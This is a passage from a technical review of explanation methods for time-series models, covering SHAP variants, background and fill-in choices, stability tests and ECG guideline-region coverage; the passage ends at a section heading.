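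| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

TimeSHAP and ShapTime are versions of SHAP for time series, and TS-MULE is a version of LIME. FIT and WinIT replace a value with a draw from a learned generator, while Dynamask learns a mask and blurs the masked values. No method is clearly right on all three models. The preprint counts any score above zero as a detected dependence, so a score of 0.01 counts as an error for TS-MULE and a success for Dynamask. FIT and WinIT are right on two models, the same number as a method that always returns zero.

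According to a diagram caption in the preprint, a marginal score gives the first step the same value under $f_1$ and $f_2$ and so cannot separate them. Kernel SHAP separates them easily, with values of 0.00 and 0.42. The proof behind the caption uses a different quantity, the average change in the expected output when only $x_1$ is known. It is proportional to $|\beta\delta|$ for $f_1$ and to $|\beta\delta + \gamma|$ for $f_2$. These are equal only if $\gamma = -2\beta\delta$, which would be −1 for $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$.

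The preprint wrongly extends this result to SHAP in general, stating that both marginal and conditional SHAP give the first step a nonzero score under $f_1$. Only conditional SHAP does, with a score of $0.25x_1$ in this example. Marginal SHAP gives the first step zero, because changing $x_1$ while holding $x_2$ fixed never changes $f_1$.

When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are perfectly dependent, conditional separation requires both to score zero, because neither adds anything once the other is known. This leaves the forecast without any cause, whereas the preprint's diagram shows an arrow from the second step. Adding a little Gaussian noise to the second value would restore the arrow, but every pair of values could then occur. Since $f_1$ and $f_3$ differ on most pairs, on-manifold evaluation would no longer require equal scores for them.

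The $f_3$ column shows that gradients and marginal SHAP react to how a model behaves on inputs that never occur, and the worked example confirms this by hand. The table does not support the wider claim that autocorrelation alone makes Kernel SHAP, TimeSHAP or gradients indicate a dependence that does not exist. The preprint proposes replacing the map with a larger array that records which variable influences which, and at what delay, but leaves open how to compute entries that meet both conditions.

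### Too many coalitions

*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) explains forecasts made from 24 hourly steps of 14 climate variables. If each of the 336 cells is a player, there are $2^{336}$ coalitions (subsets of the players), or about $10^{101}$.

They therefore sample random orderings and restore the masked cells one at a time, which takes 337 model runs per ordering. They also run each ordering in reverse. Each cell in any pair then comes first once, so effects that involve only pairs of cells average out exactly. For a linear forecaster under their squared-error score, one ordering and its reverse give the exact answer. For other models, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs of orderings, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

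| Forecaster and data | Error with 1 pair | 32 pairs | 64 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, climate | 22.4% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| LSTM, electricity transformer | 6.4% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Transformer network, exchange rates | 175.3% | 36.4% | 25.9% |
| Linear model, any of the three datasets | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These errors are relative to the size of the scores and were measured against a run with 128 pairs, which has some error of its own. The same number of pairs can therefore be more than enough for one model and far too few for another. On the 50-by-50 grid of the 2020 benchmark, 32 pairs would take about 160,000 model runs per recording.

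Users cannot detect this error by adding up the scores. The changes along any ordering sum to the full difference between the model's outputs for the masked and the complete input, so the total is exact even if every score is inaccurate. Repeating the calculation with another random seed does reveal the error, because the map changes even though the recording is the same. Coarse summaries stabilize sooner than individual scores. In eight of the nine combinations of forecaster and dataset, one pair was enough to estimate the average position of the scores to within a quarter of a time step.

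### Exact answers for trained networks

A benchmark with planted signals cannot tell whether a misplaced score comes from the attribution method or from the network. Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026), in *MotionBench-XAI*, avoid this by calculating the correct Shapley values of each trained network. Their simulated recordings imitate a moving skeleton, with three coordinates for each joint. To label a recording, they average the coordinates of the first joint over all frames, then divide the recordings into three equal classes. The five datasets differ in how the values depend on each other:

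| Dataset | Joints | Frames | Dependence between joints | Dependence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss | 5 | 16 | Weak | Autoregressive |
| Burr (heavy-tailed values) | 5 | 20 | Weak | Autoregressive |
| Skeleton | 17 | 16 | Strong | Autoregressive |
| Gait | 17 | 16 | None | Periodic |
| Skeleton and gait | 17 | 16 | Strong | Periodic |

Papillon and colleagues trained a small fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer on each dataset. They left out the convolutional network on the two periodic datasets because it had memorised the training data. The players are time windows (four or five per recording), whole joints, or pairs of one joint and one window (20 to 68).

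Because they designed the distributions, they can calculate the expected value of any hidden part, either on its own or given the visible part. Filling in hidden parts with the first kind of value gives the correct answer for marginal SHAP, and using the second kind gives the correct answer for conditional SHAP. They evaluate every coalition when there are up to 12 players and a large sample of coalitions when there are more. They score each method against the correct answer for the version of SHAP it tries to estimate.

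The answers are exact for a slightly unusual version of SHAP. Papillon and colleagues average the fill-ins and run the model once, while Lundberg and Lee run the model on many fill-ins and average the outputs. For a nonlinear network, the two methods generally give different results.

The methods fill in missing values with anything from zeros to the output of neural networks. KS-Marginal copies the values from other recordings, and KS-Empirical copies them from similar recordings. KS-Gauss fits a joint normal distribution, and KS-VAEAC and KS-Flow use trained generative models. Each of these averages five random draws. A reference method does the same with draws from the true conditional distribution.

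Papillon and colleagues report two errors. EC1 is the mean absolute difference between the estimated and the correct scores. EC3 is 1 minus their correlation, so 0 is perfect and 1 means no linear relation. The table shows EC3 for windows, joints and joint-window combinations, in that order:

| Fill-in method | Gauss | Burr | Skeleton | Gait | Skeleton and gait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS-Marginal | 0.36 / 0.32 / 0.19 | 0.28 / 0.30 / 0.24 | 0.41 / 0.20 / 0.22 | 0.21 / 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.16 / 0.14 |
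| KS-Empirical | 0.51 / 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.48 / 0.41 / 0.39 | 0.47 / 0.28 / 0.33 | 0.31 / 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.28 / 0.27 / 0.23 |
| KS-Gauss | 0.24 / 0.21 / 0.14 | 0.23 / 0.25 / 0.24 | 0.28 / 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.69 / 0.22 / 0.38 | 0.61 / 0.14 / 0.36 |
| KS-VAEAC | 0.12 / 0.19 / 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.16 / 0.24 | 0.16 / 0.13 / 0.22 | 0.76 / 0.19 / 0.48 | 0.87 / 0.22 / 0.57 |
| KS-Flow | 0.41 / 0.29 / 0.26 | 0.29 / 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.38 / 0.23 / 0.29 | 0.78 / 0.17 / 0.40 | 0.77 / 0.19 / 0.53 |
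| True distribution, five draws | 0.21 / 0.18 / 0.13 | 0.19 / 0.19 / 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.10 / 0.18 | 0.22 / 0.16 / 0.21 | 0.22 / 0.08 / 0.22 |

The error in the last row comes from the procedure itself, mostly from using only five draws. On the first three datasets, KS-VAEAC has a lower error than sampling from the true distribution when the players are windows. Its draws vary less than real ones, as Papillon and colleagues explain, so part of its lead comes from lower noise rather than a better model of the data. The error of KS-Marginal also comes largely from the small number of draws. Filling with zeros gives the exact marginal answer here, because every value averages zero, and its EC3 for windows is 0.00.

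Papillon and colleagues conclude that generative fill-in helps only if the generative model is accurate. The results for KS-Flow support this, since its error on the first three datasets is 0.10 to 0.29 higher than KS-VAEAC's for windows and joints. A trained model is not always necessary, because KS-Gauss does better than both on Gauss when the players are joint-window combinations. Papillon and colleagues recommend hiding one player at a time and checking how well the model reconstructs it. In heart recordings, their models recovered a hidden lead almost perfectly but barely recovered a hidden time window.

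### Whether grouping matters more than the fill-in

The main conclusion of Papillon and colleagues is that the choice of players matters more than the choice of fill-in. For example, the error of KS-VAEAC on the skeleton and gait data falls from 0.87 when the players are windows to 0.22 when they are joints. In periodic data, each window nearly determines the others, so conditional SHAP has to give them nearly equal scores, as it does with perfect copies. The correct scores for periodic data vary only a third as much between windows as those for the other datasets.

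That makes the 0.87 hard to interpret, because small errors sharply lower the correlation when the correct map is almost flat. On the same windows, KS-Gauss and KS-Marginal have similar absolute errors (0.100 and 0.102), although their EC3 values are 0.61 and 0.16.

The conclusion is also weaker on the other three datasets. On Gauss, the error of KS-VAEAC ranges only from 0.12 to 0.20 when the players change, while changing the fill-in for windows gives errors from 0.12 to 0.51, so the fill-in matters more by this measure.

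Comparing the exact marginal answer with the exact conditional one gives better evidence. In the gait data, the joints are independent of each other, but each joint's motion repeats over time. The EC3 between the two answers is 0.87 with windows as players. With joints as players it is 0.00, because each player contains all the values that depend on each other, so the user no longer has to choose between marginal and conditional SHAP. If both joints and time steps depend on each other, as in the skeleton and gait data, the EC3 falls to 0.24 with joints as players but stays at 0.72 with joint-window combinations. The choice of fill-in therefore matters most for the most detailed maps.

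### Windows as players

The oldest fix for SHAP on time series is to group neighbouring steps. Le Nguyen and Ifrim describe two such methods in *TSHAP*. TimeSHAP scores whole time steps and whole channels separately, then finds important cells where a high-scoring step meets a high-scoring channel. It also prunes the distant past on the assumption that recent values matter more. WindowSHAP uses equal windows, sliding windows, or windows that it keeps splitting until it meets a stopping rule.

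Neither method changes the fill-in. In the benchmark by Papillon and colleagues, both use zeros, which happen to be the correct marginal fill-in there, but their errors range from 0.29 to 0.86. These errors must come from how the methods form the windows and estimate the scores.

TSHAP reduces the game to two players, a window $w$ and everything else. Four model outputs then give the exact Shapley value:

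$$\phi(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x) - f(x \text{ without } w) + f(w \text{ alone}) - f(\text{background})\big]$$

The method slides the window along the series and averages the scores for each step. Each window's score is exact only for its own two-player game. If three windows contain the same information and the model needs only one, each gets half of the output, so together they get 150 percent of it. The ordinary Shapley value would give each a third.

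Le Nguyen and Ifrim tested the methods on 200-step series containing two short waves, using a hand-written model that counts cycles. TSHAP's sliding windows had a recall of 0.975 but a precision of 0.486, because they spread the scores to neighbouring steps. A variant merges high-scoring windows into regions and scores each region again, which raised precision to 0.952 but lowered recall to 0.780. TSHAP took 6 seconds for the 30 test series, while WindowSHAP with equal windows took 534 seconds.

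The choice of background had an even larger effect in this test. The cosine similarity between TSHAP's scores and the answer key (1 is perfect) was −0.174 with an all-zero background, 0.708 with the average training series and 0.906 with the whole training set. Zero is often a poor stand-in for "no information". When Le Nguyen and Ifrim gave all-zero series to classifiers trained on 49 datasets, the classifiers were more than 95 percent confident in 42 cases.

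The all-zero background scored low partly because the correct answers explain why the total frequency is above or below a threshold of 60. In a regression version, where they explain why the total differs from zero, the same background scored 0.922. Whether a background is correct therefore depends on the comparison being explained.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compared eight ways of dividing a series into segments. The number of segments mattered more than the way of choosing them, and dividing the series into equal lengths worked at least as well as the other seven methods. When segments were uneven, weighting each segment's score by its size improved the results. Using zeros or the average series as the background usually gave similar results, and where they differed substantially, the average was better. The choice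 of background mattered less than in the two-wave test, but this study had no exact answers to check against, and its two evaluation methods partly disagreed.

### Groups, realistic replacements and losses

Windows that span all channels cannot show which sensor mattered. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) groups channels that depend on each other, then divides each group's recording wherever its statistical distribution changes. Each segment of each group becomes a player, which reduces the number of players by 96.9 percent on average compared with treating every cell as a player. The method still replaces the values of missing players with each channel's mean.

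Kim and Park tested their method, GroupSegment-SHAP, on simulated data. They divided the number of cells that were both highlighted and correct by the number that were either. GroupSegment-SHAP scored 0.403, and the best competitor scored 0.324. Kim and Park caution that the patterns planted in the data were themselves segments of channel groups, which may favour their method.

Grouping the channels seems to help more than choosing segments from the data. In a deletion test on power data, where higher is better, the full method scored 25.86. It scored 23.25 with equal segments and 18.15 with single channels instead of groups. With both changes, it scored 20.79, so the data-driven segments lowered the score when the channels were separate.

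GroupSegment-SHAP did less well in a test by Zhao and colleagues, who planted one signal around step 9 of one channel and another around step 17 of a different channel. It placed the signals at steps 13.0 and 11.5 on average and did not rank the two channels highest. TempShap, their own method, placed the signals at 9.4 and 16.4. The channels came in correlated blocks, so GroupSegment-SHAP, which groups channels by dependence, merged informative channels with uninformative ones.

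*GRAIL* scores features of named regions, such as the height of the QRS complex in a heartbeat, and changes the fill-in by generating a plausible new region whenever features are absent. It computes Owen values, a two-level form of the Shapley value in which the scores of a region's features add up to the region's score. After 128 random orderings, the sampling error was still about 14 percent of the average score, although the ranking of regions had almost settled.

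GRAIL can produce an unrealistic recording even when each region is realistic. By default, it draws the features of an absent region from a reference group, such as normal recordings, without regard to the other regions, so a heartbeat could combine a patient's T wave with a healthy person's QRS complex. GRAIL therefore gives a marginal explanation with more plausible pieces, not conditional SHAP. It also scored high in deletion tests even though a check of its generator showed that the generator's stated uncertainty was wrong. Those scores depend heavily on the replacement used in the test. On simulated signals, GRAIL scored highest (0.872) when the test used GRAIL's own kind of replacement, but it scored −0.184 with an artificial filler, for which Integrated Gradients scored 0.568.

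TempShap keeps single cells as players but changes the quantity that they share. Its payoff is the forecast's negative squared error:

$$v(S) = -\big(y - \hat y_S\big)^2$$

Here $y$ is the true outcome and $\hat y_S$ is the forecast from the cells in $S$, with the other cells set to their mean. A positive score means the cell made the forecast more accurate, so a cell that moves the forecast far in the wrong direction gets a negative score. The method can only explain past forecasts, because it needs the true outcome.

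TempShap also handles repeated information better than removing one cell at a time. When two noisy copies of one signal had a correlation of 0.98, TempShap gave the pair 104 percent of the value lost when both were removed, while removing cells one at a time gave it 50 percent. At a correlation of 0.20, the difference was within the variation between runs. TempShap is still a marginal method, so it evaluates forecasts on off-manifold inputs.

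### What grouping gives up

Grouping both steps into one player can solve the problem in the two-step example. Marginal and conditional SHAP then both give that player a score of 1, under $f_1$ as well as $f_3$. With 12 or fewer players, a computer can also evaluate every coalition (at most 4,096), which removes the sampling error. However, the group's score no longer shows which step the model uses.

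A group's score also doesn't show how much each cell in it contributes. If one cell adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3, the group scores zero. Software that colours every cell in a group equally produces a broad map by design. A five-step window over 50 channels covers 250 cells, so if only one is informative, only 0.4 percent of the highlighted cells are correct.

A group's score is also not simply the sum of the scores its cells would get on their own. When Zhao and colleagues made whole channels the players in the test with two copied signals, the pair's share rose from about 100 percent of its joint value to 347 percent. Removing a channel's entire history while its copy remains creates very unusual inputs, and the coalitions also differ. Scores from maps with different groupings are therefore not comparable.

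The grouping also has to match the question. Windows suit questions about when something happened, and groups of channels suit questions about which sensors mattered. The scores are least sensitive to the fill-in when strongly dependent cells are grouped together. Dividing such a group's score among its cells afterwards would bring back the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP, which differ most for strongly dependent cells.

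## Tests that repeat an explanation after a small change

Papillon and colleagues could calculate the correct scores for their networks only because they had designed the data. For an ordinary recording, nobody knows the correct map. Researchers can still check whether a method is consistent by changing something that should not matter, confirming that the prediction stays the same, and comparing the maps from before and after.

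If only the random seed changes, any difference between the maps comes from the method, but if the recording changes, a faithful map may have to change too. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes two definitions of stability. One requires similar explanations for similar inputs, and the other requires an explanation to change very little when unimportant inputs vary slightly. The second is fairer because it allows the map to change when important inputs do, but applying it requires already knowing which inputs are unimportant to the network, which is what the map is meant to show.

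### Measuring how alike two maps are

Kendall's rank correlation compares only the order of the scores. If two maps put $A$ pairs of cells in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{A - D}{A + D}$$

A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. At 0.94, the maps order 97 percent of pairs the same way. At 0.04, they do so for 52 percent, about as often as two random rankings would.

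Cosine similarity treats each map as one long list of numbers and ignores its overall scale:

$$\cos(R, R') = \frac{\sum_i R_i R'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i R_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i R_i'^2}}$$

In the formula from Löffler and colleagues, maximum sensitivity is the largest distance between the map of a recording and the map of any slightly altered version of it. Average sensitivity uses the mean distance instead.

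These measures can disagree sharply. The maps (10, 1, 2, 3) and (10, 3, 2, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.96 because they share the same large score in the same position, but their Kendall rank correlation is 0 because the three small scores are in reverse order. The distance between the maps is 2.8, and it would double if the method reported scores in units half as large. Cosine similarity also needs a reference value when the maps contain only absolute values, because two unrelated maps made from the absolute values of normally distributed random numbers have a cosine similarity of about 0.64.

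### The same window in different places

Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) published an early study of this kind on time series, *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*. They took windows from five real one-channel datasets, including electricity demand and heartbeats, and placed each window in one channel of a grid of random noise, at the start, in the middle or at the end. The grid had four channels and was five thirds as long as the window.

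Balestra and colleagues trained an LSTM, a TCN and a transformer on all three placements. They made maps with feature permutation (shuffling values between recordings), feature ablation (a form of occlusion) and Integrated Gradients. They then compared only the scores inside the window, matching each cell to the same cell in the other placements.

In a further test, they swapped the window's channel with a noise channel and checked whether the scores moved with it. These are the average rank correlations over the five datasets:

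| Network | Method | Window moved in time | Channels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Feature permutation | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| LSTM | Feature ablation | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| TCN | Feature permutation | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| TCN | Feature ablation | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| TCN | Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Transformer | Feature permutation | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Transformer | Feature ablation | 0.00 | 0.40 |
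| Transformer | Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.33 |

The networks differed most on the Power Demand dataset. With feature permutation, moving the window gave a correlation of 0.94 for the LSTM, 0.48 for the TCN and 0.04 for the transformer.

The LSTM's high figures are not evidence that its maps are good. Balestra and colleagues explain that its scores are concentrated on the last time steps. If scores simply rise towards the end of the recording, the window's cells rank in the same order wherever the window is. When the Power Demand window was at the start, only 4 percent of its cells were among the highest-scored cells in the LSTM's feature-permutation map.

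The transformer's low figures are not always a sign of bad maps either. With feature ablation on the same dataset, 82.5 percent of the window's cells were among the highest-scored, although the rank correlation between placements was −0.05. If all the cells in a window matter about equally, small differences decide their order, and the order can change completely while the heatmap still highlights the same block. (The recall table has identical figures for the middle and end placements in every row, probably by mistake, so only the figures for the start are safe to use.)

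### Whether the network or the method changed

Balestra and colleagues treat low correlations as a fault of the explanations, but they don't report the networks' accuracy or whether the predicted probabilities stayed the same when the window moved. A network can predict the same class for a different reason after such a move. A transformer usually receives a code for each step's position, and any of the three networks may have learned to give late steps more weight.

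If the order of feature ablation's scores changes after the window moves, the network's response to losing the window's cells has also changed, and the new map is as accurate a record of that response as the old one. Integrated Gradients has no random part, so with a fixed baseline and enough steps along the path, its map also changes only if the network responds differently. Feature permutation shuffles values at random. Repeating it with nothing changed would show how much of the difference is due to the shuffling, but the study reports no such control.

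The channel swap is harder to interpret because Balestra and colleagues trained separate networks on the original and the swapped data. A fairer test would swap two channels in the recording and the matching weights in the network's first layer, which keeps the output the same without retraining. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion would then return the same scores with the two channels exchanged, provided that the baseline values are exchanged too. The low correlations for Integrated Gradients and feature ablation in the swap test must therefore come from differences between the trained networks or their noisy inputs, not from channel order alone.

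Retraining alone can have a large effect on an explanation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports an experiment, not on time series, in which 50 models were trained on the same data with different random seeds. On a fixed test set, the SHAP ranking was unstable for 23 percent of pairs of inputs. When the test set also varied, this rose to 37 percent. In the worst case on the fixed test set, the order of a pair flipped about half the time.

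The ranking of two inputs can be expected to flip between retrained networks if the inputs carry nearly the same information, because each network can rely on either one. A ranking that is faithful to each network then has to flip, unless it ranks the two inputs equally. Neighbouring steps of an autocorrelated series also carry nearly the same information, so comparing maps from retrained networks is a poor way to test an attribution method.

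### Noise added to the recording

Höllig, Thoma and Grimm (2023) built *XTSC-Bench*, a software benchmark whose measures include maximum and average sensitivity. It contains 60 one-channel and 60 multichannel datasets of 50 steps, generated with the same recipe as the 2020 benchmark. The researchers trained a convolutional network and a small LSTM on each dataset, and evaluated explanations only for classifiers with more than 90 percent accuracy. The attribution methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Gradient SHAP and occlusion, each with and without Temporal Saliency Rescaling, and LEFTIST, a version of LIME for time series. They also tested two methods that explain a prediction by producing an altered recording that the network classifies differently.

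On one-channel data, methods that replace values were less sensitive to small changes than the two that produce altered recordings. Höllig and colleagues attribute this to replacement methods using only the network's output, whereas gradients depend on its inner workings, which may change with the input. That is a reason to expect occlusion to be steadier than gradients, but they report a different comparison. They show the sensitivities only as box plots averaged over all datasets and networks, so the size of the differences on any one network is unknown. Across all their criteria, no method clearly beat plain gradients and occlusion, and the methods differed more on multichannel data.

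Both sensitivity measures assume that the network's output stays about the same when the recording is altered. Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024), in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, object that the network may behave differently on the altered recording. They point to measures by Agarwal and colleagues that also account for changes in the input, the network's internal values or its output.

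*DynSHAP* (2026) uses relative input stability, the version based on the input, for models that predict survival from repeated measurements. It compares marginal and conditional SHAP after adding Gaussian noise. On simulated data and one medical dataset, the logarithm of the instability score was about three times as high for conditional SHAP as for marginal SHAP. The paper suggests that the regressions used to fill in missing values add variance. Noise in one cell also changes the values that conditional SHAP fills in for other cells, which is a more direct source of instability.

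On a third dataset, the two versions were about equally unstable, at 3.49 on the logarithmic scale. If the logarithm is natural, the relative change in the map was about 33 times the relative change in the input. *DynSHAP* notes that even this range is considered stable in the literature. The map's scores should change when the predictions do, and *DynSHAP* warns that the model may have overfitted these sparse data, so that the noise changed its predictions drastically.

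### Differences from one recording to the next

Wei and colleagues use "robustness" in another sense, to mean that a method finds influential time steps in nearly all recordings. They replace the highest-scored time steps in every test recording and examine how much the resulting drop in the class score varies across recordings, rather than comparing two maps of one recording.

In the main example, replacing the 15 percent of steps that DeepSHAP ranked highest lowered the normalised class score by 0.66 on average, but the drop varied widely between recordings. In two of the four recordings shown, the highlighted steps clustered in the short burst of waves that distinguishes the classes, and the score fell sharply. In the other two, the highlighted steps were scattered over the whole series, and the score hardly fell. DeepSHAP can therefore give a focused map for one recording and a broad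 map for another from the same dataset.

Wei and colleagues summarise the spread by its skewness and kurtosis. Skewness is negative when most recordings show a large drop and a few show a small one, which is the desired pattern. Kurtosis is high when most drops are tightly bunched. They applied six methods to a convolutional network, a bidirectional LSTM and a transformer on 20 public datasets. DeepSHAP had the best average performance and consistency on the convolutional network, and Shapley value sampling did best on the other two. Kernel SHAP had the lowest average performance on every dataset with every network.

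They also trained new networks on simulated data with signal-to-noise ratios of 20, 15 and 10 decibels, so the signal had 100, 32 and 10 times the power of the noise. Shapley value sampling was the most robust method. Because the networks were new each time, the experiment shows how well the methods work on noisy tasks, not whether noise changes a given network's map.

Kernel SHAP had a high kurtosis in these noise tests because its drops bunched near zero, which means it failed consistently on almost every recording. Wei and colleagues therefore advise looking at spread only after a method has done well on average. A good map can also produce a small drop, because a recording far from the boundary between classes can lose many important steps without changing the prediction. When Wei and colleagues calibrated the transformer's probabilities to test for this, the methods became more consistent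 but their ranking stayed the same.

### Ten background sets for one recording

Kim and Park tested how much the choice of background data changes the maps from six versions of SHAP, including GroupSegment-SHAP, which scores stretches of related channels together. For one recording from each of four datasets, they computed each method's map with ten different background sets and compared the maps by cosine similarity. Kernel SHAP's maps varied most. GroupSegment-SHAP's maps were consistently similar, and those from WindowSHAP and TSHAP were fairly stable. The stability of TimeSHAP and SequenceSHAP, which scores longer stretches of time, depended on the dataset.

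The test keeps the network and the recording fixed, which makes it cleaner than moving a window or adding noise. But it covers only four recordings, and its design favours methods that estimate few scores. Kim and Park gave every method the same number of model runs. A heart recording in their data has 12,000 cells, so Kernel SHAP has to estimate 12,000 scores from those runs, while GroupSegment-SHAP estimates only about 32. Kernel SHAP's estimates are therefore much noisier.

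They also spread each player's score evenly over its cells before comparing the maps. If two maps contain the same true scores plus independent errors that are, on average, as large as those scores, their cosine similarity is about 0.5. Averaging over blocks of 100 cells with the same true score raises it to 0.99, even though the method that produced the scores hasn't improved.

The background sets may not have differed much. The masking rule uses only each channel's mean, and in the main experiments the background contained up to 3,000 training samples. If the ten sets were as large, their means would be almost equal, and Kernel SHAP's own sampling error would be a more likely cause of its variation than the background. Changing the seed while keeping the background fixed would show how much of the variation comes from sampling.

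### Neighbouring EEG windows

A monitoring system produces a new map whenever its window moves forward, as with consecutive predictions in intensive care. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a reliability index for such sequences. They average the distance $d$ between the maps of neighbouring inputs and convert it to a score between 0 and 1:

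$$\text{reliability} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} d\big(R(x_t), R(x_{t+1})\big)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of inputs in the sequence. The index has further versions for added noise, duplicated inputs, changes in the data and successive stages of training. In their EEG experiment, Sengupta and colleagues report that DeepSHAP's scores jumped from one window to the next, while Integrated Gradients changed smoothly and reached a reliability of 0.977. They suggest that DeepSHAP jumps because it calculates each window's map separately, but Integrated Gradients does too, so this cannot explain the difference.

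The paper's results table does not support the contrast between Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP. It lists an average change between neighbouring EEG windows of 0.0236 for Integrated Gradients, 0.0121 for DeepSHAP and 0.0042 for random scores. By these figures, DeepSHAP was smoother than Integrated Gradients, and random scores were smoothest. The column may be mislabelled, since other columns seem to contain reliability scores under a heading for changes. But if 0.0236 is a reliability score, Integrated Gradients was extremely unreliable, and the reported 0.977 is wrong. The EEG sequence was also simulated, and the network was small and fully connected. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer Integrated Gradients to DeepSHAP on EEG.

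The index has a more general problem when each input is a sliding window. Suppose a spike is at step 20 of one window and step 19 of the next. Two perfect maps of the spike highlight different positions, so their cosine similarity is 0 even though they mark the same moment. Comparing the maps requires first aligning them by clock time, as Balestra and colleagues did.

### Stable maps that explain nothing

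Sengupta and colleagues used deliberately poor explanations to show that a perfectly stable map can be useless. They measured usefulness by training a linear model on the top-ranked inputs and recording the share of variance it explained:

| Explanation | Reliability over time | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Map that depends only on the label | 0.63 | 0.73 |
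| Average map for every input | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Constant scores | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Gradient times input gave the most useful explanation but was the least stable, scoring only 0.21 on Sengupta and colleagues' index. They conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient, and recommend combining the index with a test of usefulness. Given that score, even "necessary" is too strong if reliability means a high value of the index. Höllig and colleagues give a similar example from one recording. A LIME-like method produced identical maps before and after a small change, but the maps missed the planted signal. They prefer the gradient map, which was less stable but closer to the signal.

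In some networks, a small change in the input changes the gradient so much that a faithful map has to change too. One example is a network that outputs the larger of two values, as a max-pooling layer does. For the inputs (1.01, 1.00), the output is 1.01 and the gradient is (1, 0). For (1.00, 1.01), the output is still 1.01, but the gradient is (0, 1). The cosine similarity between these two correct gradient maps is 0.

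With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients flips in the same way, from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1.01). The Shapley value moves only from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51), because either input could supply nearly the whole output if the other were missing. It is much more stable here but also broader, since it highlights both inputs when the network passes on only one. A repeat test would rank the Shapley value far above the gradient, although both are correct.

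A repeat test is more informative if the tester also compares maps of different recordings and different predicted classes. If repeated maps of one recording have a rank correlation of 0.9, and maps for opposite classes do too, the stability comes from a pattern that the method or the network produces every time. The LSTM maps of Balestra and colleagues would probably fail this comparison, because their scores are concentrated on the last time steps and so look much the same for any recording.

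## Studies of heart and intensive-care recordings

Electrocardiograms are useful for checking whether maps look alike regardless of what the model predicts, because cardiologists diagnose different diseases from different parts of the heartbeat. Clinical guidelines specify where a doctor should look, so researchers can compare the maps with those regions even though the recordings contain no planted signal.

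### Three regions of the heartbeat

A heartbeat on an ECG begins with a small bump called the P wave. The QRS complex follows, and its highest point, the R-peak, is usually the largest value in the beat. The beat ends with a broader bump, the T wave. Two stretches of low signal matter for diagnosis: the PR interval, from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, and the ST segment, from the end of the QRS complex to the start of the T wave.

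Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, trained four convolutional networks on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ten-second recordings with 12 leads. Each network detects one condition:

- Atrioventricular block delays the signal between the upper and lower chambers, which lengthens the PR interval.
- Ischemia, a reduced blood supply to the heart muscle, raises or lowers the ST segment.
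- Right and left bundle branch block delay the signal on one side of the heart, which widens and deforms the QRS complex.

The networks were accurate, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.93 to 0.99. Two cardiologists set the boundaries of the region that the guidelines name for each condition.

Gumpfer and colleagues applied 13 gradient-based methods to recordings that the networks had correctly classified as diseased. They cut two heartbeats from each recording and stretched or compressed each to 500 steps. They kept only positive scores, scaled them to between 0 and 1, dropped those below 0.05 and added up the rest over all heartbeats and leads. Coverage is the percentage of this total that falls in the guideline region:

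$$C = 100 \cdot \frac{\sum_{b,l,t} M_t\, R^+_{b,l,t}}{\sum_{b,l,t} R^+_{b,l,t}}$$

Here $b$ indexes heartbeats, $l$ leads and $t$ time steps, and $M_t$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. Summing over many heartbeats reveals recurring patterns in a method's explanations that a single heatmap cannot show.

Random scores have a coverage of 34.0 percent for the PR interval, 38.1 percent for the ST segment and 31.9 percent for the QRS complex. These figures should equal each region's share of the beat, but they add up to 104 percent, even though the T wave should lie outside all three regions. The regions must therefore overlap and be wider than the parts of the beat they are named after.

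### Why multiplying by the input follows signal size

Ancona and colleagues show that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, the epsilon rule of LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion can all be written in one form. With a baseline of zero, it is

$$R_i = x_i \, s_i$$

where $s_i$ is some kind of slope, such as the slope at the input or an average along a path. If the R-peak is 1 millivolt high and the ST segment deviates by 0.1 millivolts, the ST segment needs a slope ten times as steep to get the same score.

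Gumpfer and colleagues measured this effect with Spearman's rank correlation between the absolute signal values and the absolute scores. Averaged over the four conditions, the correlation was 0.69 for Integrated Gradients, 0.67 for LRP's epsilon rule, 0.65 for SmoothGrad times input and 0.57 for gradient times input, but only 0.07 for the plain gradient.

Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge that the formula itself produces part of this correlation. If the slopes were unrelated to the signal's size, and the logarithms of both were normally distributed with equal spread, the formula alone would produce a rank correlation of 0.69 between signal size and score, the same as for Integrated Gradients. A correlation of this size is therefore not evidence that the network relies on high peaks.

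High scores at R-peaks are not necessarily wrong, because a high peak can contribute a lot relative to a flat line even if the model's gradient there is modest. But a doctor may take a highlighted R-peak as a sign of disease, even though every heartbeat has one.

### Coverage of the guideline regions

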